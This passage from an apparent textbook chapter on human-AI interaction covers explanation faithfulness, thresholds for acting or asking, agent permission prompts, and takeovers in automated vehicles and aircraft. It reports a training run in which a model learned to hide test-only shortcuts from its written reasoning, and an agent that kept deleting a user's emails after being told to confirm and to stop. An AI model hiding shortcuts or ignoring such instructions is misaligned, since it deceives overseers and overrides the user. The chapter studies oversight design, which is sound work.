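An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. Faithfulness is similar to soundness in the principles of explanatory debugging. Fok and Weld argue that when someone has a single decision to make, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation makes the output easy to check. If a model guessed Einstein's birthplace and then looked for a passage to support the guess, the passage would still show whether the guess was right.

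Faithfulness matters more when users want to predict the system's behaviour, correct it or find out whether it used something it shouldn't have. Suppose the office agent ranks an applicant low because of the university on the CV, but its explanation cites a lack of management experience. The manager can confirm that the applicant has never managed anyone and still not learn that the university was the reason for the low ranking.

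Language models can easily produce such explanations. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph supporting each. These paragraphs resembled the ones it wrote when simply asked the question, so a reader can't tell from the prose whether the model reached its answer for the reasons it gives.

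Many people assume that an AI system's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some believed this because of the sources and others because of the step-by-step format. Three participants, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. Kim and colleagues note that users can't reliably judge faithfulness without access to the model's internals, and that even developers find it extremely difficult.

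Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may be more informative than a justification written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. But a model can use a fact or shortcut that it never writes down, and training can make this more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, such as writing a program that works only on the test cases. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

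A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. If the penalty depends on what the text contains, it rewards both equally. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the growing share that the model took without mentioning them. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

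### Showing a model's reasoning to users

Written reasoning is still worth showing to users because it can reveal problems. If the office agent writes that it couldn't find this month's price and used last month's, the manager has found a mistake before signing the contract. The manager learns much less from reasoning that mentions no problems, because the agent may have guessed without saying so. An interface shouldn't present such reasoning as proof that the agent did the work properly.

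The application can log some of what the agent does, such as which files it opened, which searches failed and which tests it ran, without relying on the agent's own account. An interface should keep this log separate from the model's reasoning and link the two where possible. The manager could then see that the agent opened the pages of only two of the five hotels it reported comparing. The log can't show how the agent weighed what it read, but it makes part of the account easy to verify.

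How an explanation is labelled also matters, because people readily take a model's prose as a description of how it works. A heading such as "Why the agent chose this hotel" implies that the text is a faithful account of the choice. "Notes the model wrote while working" would be a more accurate heading, though a less satisfying one.

To find out whether an input influenced an output, a company can change that input and run the system again. If a manager suspects that an agent ranking CVs favours certain universities, the company can remove the universities' names and compare the rankings. One run of each version is not enough. This counterfactual test relies on the system's behaviour, so it works even if the model's written reasons are incomplete.

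Google's result is also a reason for caution about feedback buttons. Users would probably give low ratings to reasoning that shows an agent guessed or took a shortcut. If a company trained the model on those ratings, the model could learn to leave this information out of its reasoning. This is an inference from one accidental training run with a different kind of penalty, but a company can easily guard against the risk by asking users to rate the finished work and keeping their ratings of the reasoning out of training.

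## When a system should act, ask or wait

People miss many of a system's mistakes even when it explains itself, so designers have to choose which actions a person should check. An office agent that has drafted an email to a client can send it, ask the manager whether to send it, or leave it in the drafts folder. Sending it may be a mistake, asking takes the manager's attention, and an unsent draft does no good.

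### Horvitz's principles

Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, describe a 1997 debate between the interface researchers Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman. Maes wanted software agents that learn a user's habits and offer help unprompted. Shneiderman preferred tools that users operate directly, because users can then predict what will happen and feel in charge. The two came to agree that users should also be able to control agents directly. Mixed-initiative interfaces combine the two approaches, so that either the person or the system can take the next step.

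Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists 12 principles. Automation should be worth more to the user than doing the task by hand. The system should allow for its uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh the likely benefit of acting against the likely harm, and ask when a question would settle an important doubt. It should time interruptions to distract the user as little as possible. Users should be able to start and stop it quickly, and its wrong guesses should cause them little trouble. When unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. It should also let users refine its results, behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

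Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologised and disappeared. It also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because timing data showed that people wanted to read them first.

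### The threshold for acting

The choice between acting and waiting has four possible outcomes, because the system may act or not, and the user may want the action or not. Let *b* be the benefit of performing a wanted action instead of leaving it undone, and *c* the cost of performing an unwanted one. If the user wants the action with probability *p*, acting has an expected value, compared with waiting, of:

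*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The system should act when this is above zero, so when *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, or:

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

Suppose that sending a wanted email has a benefit of 1 and sending an unwanted one has a harm of 9. The agent should send the email only if *p* is above 0.9, the same threshold as in the example of deleting spam. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

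Asking is a third option. Suppose a question takes time and attention that the user values at 0.2, and the user always answers correctly. The agent then sends only wanted emails, so asking is worth *p* − 0.2.

- Asking is better than waiting when *p* − 0.2 > 0, so when *p* > 0.2.
- Acting is better than asking when *p* − 9(1 − *p*) > *p* − 0.2. This simplifies to 9(1 − *p*) < 0.2, so *p* must be above 0.978.

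The agent should therefore wait below 0.2, act above 0.978 and ask in between. This assumes that the user has time to answer, which a driver approaching a red light doesn't have.

It also assumes that people read the question. If users approve half of the unwanted emails they are asked about, asking prevents only half of the harm. Its value is then *p* − 4.5(1 − *p*) − 0.2, or 5.5*p* − 4.7.

- Asking is better than waiting when 5.5*p* > 4.7, so when *p* > 0.855.
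- Acting is better than asking when 10*p* − 9 > 5.5*p* − 4.7. This gives 4.5*p* > 4.3, so *p* must be above 0.956.

Asking is now the best choice over only about a tenth of the probability scale, down from most of it. At a probability of 0.5, the value of asking has fallen from 0.3 to −1.95, because the user approves an email they didn't want to send one time in four.

| Share of unwanted emails that users approve | Wait | Ask | Act |
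|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.978 | Above 0.978 |
| Half | Below 0.855 | 0.855 to 0.956 | Above 0.956 |
| 78% or more | Below 0.9 | Never | Above 0.9 |

With these values, asking can be worthwhile only if users catch at least 22% of unwanted actions. A larger penalty for mistakes barely lowers that threshold, which stays above 20%, because it also makes waiting more attractive. Reducing the penalty for asking to 0.1 has more effect, lowering the threshold to 11%.

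### From one decision to a long task

An agent that browses, compares prices and buys something takes many steps, and an early error can make the later steps wrong too. Even if errors were independent, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would have only a 36% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended Horvitz's approach to such tasks. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Participants typically checked the result, searched the history for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps. Frequent checks take time but leave less to search and redo. The paper's model estimates the chance of an error at each step and finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

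In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished about 14% faster when they followed the model's schedule for checking than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the schedule.

The model assumes that every check is correct, but the first eight people failed to identify an error in 5 of their 40 trials. It also counts only time, so it assumes the agent can fix every mistake by redoing the work. Actions that can't be undone, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket or emailing the wrong client, need a different kind of protection.

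### Approving each step

The most cautious design is to ask the user before every action. This suits a short task, but a long task can produce hundreds of prompts. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. For a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

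The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in the email example, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low to justify a question with a penalty of 0.2, and barely high enough if the penalty is 0.1.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. They also reported paying more attention when the risk was higher, with 77% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges.

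Even an attentive user can't judge an action if the prompt leaves out its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, they had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A manager can judge the risk of an email better if the prompt reads "Email the salary file to 340 people" rather than "Send to the staff list".

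Describing an assistant's actions in everyday language may help users supervise it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action separately saw descriptions in everyday language and let through 40% of the unrequested actions.

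That is close to the half assumed in the email example, but people may still welcome an action they did not request. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post saying they were travelling.

### Limits set in advance

A user can settle some questions before the agent starts by capping its spending or restricting it to one folder. Developers seem comfortable with such limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81% were more willing to grant access with a clear boundary.

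However, people who can set rules in advance may still leave most decisions until the agent asks. A second group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent then asked about during the day.

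Overall, the group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that approved actions one at a time. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although the study can't show this. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some people only for the group that wrote rules.

Most of the weakness was in the "ask" rules, since "never" rules stopped every action they covered. Limits also have to be built into the software around the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox. It began deleting messages anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

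### Agreeing on a plan first

An agent can also show its planned steps and let the user change them before it starts. Someone booking a trip may not care which buttons the agent clicks but may care that it plans to look only at hotels near the airport.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agent browses the web, writes code and handles files. The agent first asks about anything unclear in the request, then proposes a list of steps that the user can edit. It starts work only when the user accepts the plan. While it works, the user can pause it, take over its browser and hand control back.

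Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of this help by having a language model play the user on 162 research questions. The system's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, which real users seldom have, and it supplied the final answer itself on 18% of the questions. The test shows that a well-informed user can help a weak agent with few interruptions. The benefit would probably be smaller with a stronger agent.

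People seem to consider plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. But some of this difference must arise because a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a routine command does.

An agent can run into situations its plan doesn't cover, such as an item selling out or a website charging residents less than visitors. In a 12-person study of Magentic-UI, participants kept changing their plans during the work, and some were frustrated when the agent didn't adapt.

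### Pausing before irreversible actions

Magentic-UI also asks for approval during a task, but only where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Some actions, such as uploading a file, always need approval, and some, such as scrolling, never do. Others, such as clicking a button, may or may not be reversible, so a separate language model judges each case.

Participants wanted this check for payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought it unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted a third choice besides yes and no, to tell the agent what to do instead. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that a prompt let users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach.

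This design could remove most prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to classify nearly a million actions by third-party agents built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so the design would prompt the user about twice in a task of 250 actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where earlier versions of files are usually saved, so an agent that shops or handles email would probably need to ask more often.

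Reversible actions can also cause harm, and some irreversible actions are easy to overlook. Reading a private message changes nothing in the mailbox, but the agent can't undo having read it. Publishing a post is also irreversible once people have seen it, even if the agent later deletes it.

### Action logs and undo

Undo makes mistakes less harmful, which lowers the threshold for acting. If undo makes an unwanted action only as bad as a missed one, instead of nine times as bad, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when asking isn't an option. If undoing an action takes no more effort than answering a question, the system should never ask. For example, moving a message back to the inbox takes about as long as answering "Should I file this?", and if the system files without asking, users who want the message filed don't have to do anything.

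Designers can also delay some irreversible actions so that people have time to cancel them. An email agent could hold each message for ten minutes and let the manager veto it, as at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The delay helps only if the manager is there to cancel the action, so the agent shouldn't treat silence as approval of a large payment.

Users must also notice a mistake before they can undo it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how the 12 participants checked Magentic-UI's work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of the participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the right answer.

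The system had recorded its steps in text and screenshots, but participants found the record long and repetitive. In a second small study, the researchers compared three summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

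The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A better log can therefore save time without making the work safer. Participants also wanted to return to the step that went wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there, which is more useful than undoing a whole task.

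### What people do as they gain experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic later reported that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

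Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and not every interruption is supervision. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

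The agent often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were requests for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### Fewer questions or closer supervision

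The argument for asking users fewer questions is that a prompt nobody reads offers no protection and makes the next one easier to ignore. Repetition doesn't make software less attentive in this way. In its test, Anthropic also had an automated reviewer check the dangerous commands, and it blocked 89% of them. The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic made this reviewer the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026.

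Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it work longer, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. Anthropic also argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, which is relevant to how companies provide the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires.

The case for closer supervision is that some of the information needed to judge an action is known only to the user. An automated reviewer can detect a command that deletes a database, but it has no access to the fact that the manager promised a client a different price over lunch. A user who has stopped following the work is also poorly prepared to interrupt it. Visible safeguards can make this worse. One Magentic-UI participant felt confident leaving the agent to work because it seemed to have so many safeguards, and decided to trust it even after noticing that it was taking aquarium prices from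 an unofficial website.

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't by itself restore their attention. A third group in Yan's experiment had an automated reviewer that approved eight routine actions and sent the other 10, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for participants who were asked about all 18 actions. A day of 18 actions may be too short to cause fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts.

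The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of question. Participants in the Magentic-UI study complained about having to approve cart additions and changes they had just requested, but several wanted the agent to ask more when a task was vague. For a restaurant search, the agent could first ask about the budget and whether anyone is vegan, preferably in one message. Software can review routine clicks and file edits, and fixed limits can block some actions. The user's attention is better kept for questions only they can answer and for payments or messages they can't take back.

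## Alerts, override and handing control back to a person

An office agent can usually wait for an answer to its question about an email, but a car, ship or aircraft keeps moving when its automation reaches a limit, so someone has to take over in the time left. Much of the guidance on takeovers comes from accidents in which people had too little time to take over, or had enough time but didn't know they needed to.

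### The steps of a takeover

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The interface needs to support each step differently, and it also needs a way to handle the situation if the person does nothing.

| Step | What the interface must supply | In a car approaching a stopped lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A constant display of the current mode, and an early warning that is hard to miss | An icon shows that the car is steering, then a chime sounds and the seat vibrates |
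| Understand | A short summary of the situation | "Stopped vehicle ahead", with its position |
| Decide | The options that remain | The display shows that the lane to the right is clear |
| Act | An override that works at once and stays in force | Pressing the brake ends the automation |
| Nobody acts | A safe fallback | The car brakes by itself |

The steps use up time one after another, and then the machine needs time to respond. A warning is early enough only if:

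time left > time to detect + understand + decide + act + time for the machine to respond

Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do in that mode. It saves time at the first two steps. The pilots at Nagoya lacked it when they fought an autopilot they thought they had switched off.

### Making modes and alarms hard to miss

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground off Nantucket. Nobody was hurt. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the maker of the ship's GPS receiver.

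About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose. The NTSB explained that the receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and the autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current. The receiver sounded a one-second alarm and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in very small type on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm.

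The autopilot could have caught the problem, because the receiver marked its positions as invalid. But the autopilot's manufacturer expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The NTSB asked for receivers that identify their mode to other equipment and for alarms that continue until somebody silences them.

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, add that the electronic chart combined its data into one clear picture of a ship on course, without showing how good the data were. The crew followed that picture for over 24 hours. A chart that showed the source of each position would have given them many more chances to notice the problem than a one-second alarm.

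As well as the interface, the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that a depth alarm should have sounded as the ship crossed earlier shoals, but the crew had left it set to zero metres. Crews can forget an alarm that they must set up again for every voyage.

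Loud, persistent alarms cause problems if they are often wrong. Suppose a car's sensors scan 10,000 objects, one of which is a hazard. If the sensors always flag the hazard but also flag one harmless object in 1,000, the driver gets about ten false alarms for each real one. Engineers may then make the system slower to react, as Uber did with its test cars.

### Warning people in time

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a human operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The timeline comes from the NTSB, which had the car's data and a video of the operator.

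| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing her earlier positions at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, then holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
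| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when one began. Stopping from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds even with maximum braking, so an alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not have given anyone time to stop.

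An attentive operator would probably not have needed the alert. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the woman was ahead of it under streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to detect her and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

Uber's decisions had increased the need for the operator to watch the road and made it less likely that she would. The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB also noted that the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk and had a high level of methamphetamine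 in her blood.

The same car handled planned takeovers much better. Before it left its mapped route, it gave the operator an early alert. If she did nothing, it sounded another and began to slow down. Uber had applied the guidelines only to takeovers the car could predict.

Experiments suggest that drivers who look back at the road late may not be able to avoid a collision. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared only after drivers looked back from a task inside the car, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average after glances at the task shorter than 1.1 seconds, and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they averaged 2 seconds and collided more often. They were driving manually, so people supervising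 automation may well be slower. Designers also have to allow for slow drivers, because a warning timed for the average response comes too late for many people.

People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In laboratory studies cited by the NTSB, people spotted hazards with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1% of scenes did, people missed 57% of the hazards after a brief view. Someone supervising a reliable car encounters hazards the car cannot handle far less often than in 1% of scenes.

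### An override that stays in force

People can detect a problem and respond to it but still lose control if the automation undoes their response. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

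The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it activated again soon after they released them. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, of a Lion Air flight. An alert meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

Boeing then reminded pilots that they could cut electrical power to the tail adjustment and turn a wheel by hand instead. The crew of the second aircraft, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, cut the power, but at their speed the forces on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override can therefore be in the procedures and still fail in the conditions where people need it.

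US accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Its simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, so the test pilots had an easier job than the real crews. Indonesian investigators also found that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was miscalibrated and that maintenance records were incomplete, and they criticised how the crew handled the emergency. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter.

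### Checking that the driver is watching

A warning may have only seconds to work, so carmakers also try to keep drivers attentive beforehand. Drivers could easily satisfy the early checks without watching the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concerns a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the car nor the driver braked, according to NHTSA. NHTSA (2018) reported that in line-of-sight tests, a driver could see the whole lorry from 961 feet away. At 70 mph, a car covers that distance in about nine seconds.

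Autopilot inferred the driver's attention from the force he applied to the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected that force for 25 seconds in total. The NTSB found that the lorry driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving for so long, as a contributing factor. After a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, the NTSB again cited the design, along with Tesla's failure to restrict the system to the conditions it was meant for.

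Cameras that track the driver's eyes are a clear improvement, but a crude rule can make poor use of their data. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded its investigation of two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, was operating in hands-free mode in both cars.

BlueCruise alerted drivers who looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road generally restarted the count. A driver could therefore alternate between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds indefinitely, watching the road 4% of the time without getting an alert.

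Similarly, the driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, spent four of the last five seconds before impact looking at the navigation screen and one looking at the road, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive. The stopped car had been in his line of sight for about 12 seconds.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in another car and found that the camera system recorded a look at the phone as a look through the windscreen.

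BlueCruise's safe fallback was to brake the car to about 6 mph or to a stop if the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alerts. It could not help here because the system didn't recognise the inattention that would have triggered it. The cars' cruise control also did not respond to stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid braking for signs and bridges, and the owner's manual omitted this. Emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate.

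Other people's actions and the drivers' own condition also mattered. The driver of the stopped car in San Antonio was very drunk, which may be why he had stopped there. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for top ratings. The system must warn drivers when they look away for three seconds, or when their short glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. The ten-second total resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The system must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. The EU has required some form of distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026, while the US has no equivalent standard.

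The driver in the San Antonio crash received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds beforehand, but went back to the navigation screen. Stricter alerts might have helped, but if alerts don't produce a lasting response, the system needs to do something else, such as slow the car or temporarily lock the driver out of the system, as the Dutch version of Tesla's system does.

Another approach is to leave the driver some of the work. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the automation, although the car stayed less precisely centered in its lane. In another study, drivers did more unrelated tasks when using a company's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption than its older one, so smoother automation may be harder to supervise.

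### What drivers of these cars report

Drivers' opinions cannot replace monitoring, as the Tesla drivers' mixed reports of better awareness (46%) and more complacency (45%) suggest.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed 99 interviews with users of Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. They asked whether the cars behaved as drivers and Tesla expected, and whether drivers accepted and carried out their supervisory role. Drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently. In the passages about four safety features, nobody spoke positively of a feature that had failed to work as Tesla described. Drivers therefore seem to lose trust after failures they notice, but this doesn't help with failures they miss. Most participants came from Tesla interest groups, and Tesla had selected the users of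 the early software partly by their safety scores, so the participants were probably more enthusiastic and careful than the average owner.

Beliefs about these systems also vary by brand. In a survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makes, although all three makes' systems need constant supervision. Differences between buyers may explain part of the gap, but design and marketing probably do too.

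Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months, recording her situation awareness and any trouble with the automation. She experienced mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes, and was easily distracted. Her situation awareness also became more variable. She used these findings to draw up guidelines for drivers' displays.

Endsley also found that the car replaced continuous control with separate actions. A driver who steers by hand makes small corrections all the time, while one who supervises the automation has to decide when to switch it on, adjust it or take over. These decisions are more complex, and the driver has little to do between them. Endsley was the only driver in the study and an expert on the problems she was looking for, so her study can identify difficulties but not show how common they are.

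### Whether a design may rely on a rescue

Some conclude from these accidents that a design must not depend on people to intervene when they cannot do so in time. The NTSB wrote after the Tempe crash that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Suryana and colleagues cite Banks and others, who argue that blaming drivers for failures that stem from the design of such systems is ethically questionable. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society follows the same reasoning when it demands tests with distracted operators.

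The reply is that a supervised system only has to be safer than the same person driving alone. In an invented example, people driving manually crash twice per million miles, and a system mishandles 20 hazards over the same distance. Drivers then have to catch more than 90% of those hazards for the system to reduce crashes. If they catch 85%, there are three crashes per million miles, and better monitoring that raises the share to 95% reduces that to one.

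By the same calculation, an improvement can backfire. If an update halves the mishandled hazards to ten, but drivers relax and catch only 75% of them, crashes rise from 1 to 2.5 per million miles. Lee and Seppelt report a milder case, in which antilock brakes have not produced the expected benefits, partly because drivers changed their behaviour.

It is not possible to tell from public US data which of these outcomes is typical. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total, while most other carmakers reported fewer than 32 each. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that carmakers also report the miles driven with such systems on, which would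 make it possible to calculate a crash rate, but NHTSA has not required this.

The reverse arrangement, in which the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, has better support. Researchers in Britain recreated the Tempe crash on a test track, using the same model of Volvo with its factory emergency braking switched on. The car either avoided the dummy pedestrian or hit it at a much lower speed. Emergency braking has limits, as the Ford crashes showed, but it doesn't get worse after an hour without incident, as a person's concentration can.

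Partial automation can use both arrangements if designers sort takeovers by the time available. A car that is about to leave its mapped area can warn the driver well in advance and slow down if the driver doesn't respond. If a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead, the car has to brake by itself, because a driver who is just looking up will not take over in time.

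## General guideline collections and how they were tested

General guideline collections give short rules, such as "support efficient dismissal", to designers of email or photo software, few of whom read accident reports or experiments with pilots. Researchers have tested whether designers understand these rules and whether users prefer products that follow them. There is much less evidence that following the rules helps users work better.

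### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

By 2019, advice on designing for AI was scattered across 20 years of papers in several fields, often in the closing discussion of a study about something else. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed this advice into 18 rules. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, included Horvitz, and eight of the rules correspond to his 1999 principles.

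The team arranged the rules by when a user would need them. Two cover the start of use and ask designers to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. An activity tracker follows the first by listing everything it measures. Four rules cover normal use. They ask designers to time the system's actions to suit the user's task, show information relevant to that task, respect social norms and avoid reinforcing biases. A search engine shows relevant information when a user searches for a film title and it lists today's local screenings.

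Another five rules cover mistakes. Users should be able to call up the system, dismiss it and correct it with little effort, and find out why it did what it did. When the system is unsure what the user wants, it should ask or do less. A phone keyboard does this by offering three or four words instead of inserting one.

The last seven rules cover use over time. The system should remember recent interactions, learn from the user's behaviour, change cautiously, invite specific feedback, show what effect an action will have, offer overall settings and announce changes. One social network shows the effect of an action by telling users that hiding an advert will change which adverts they see later.

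### How 168 recommendations became 18

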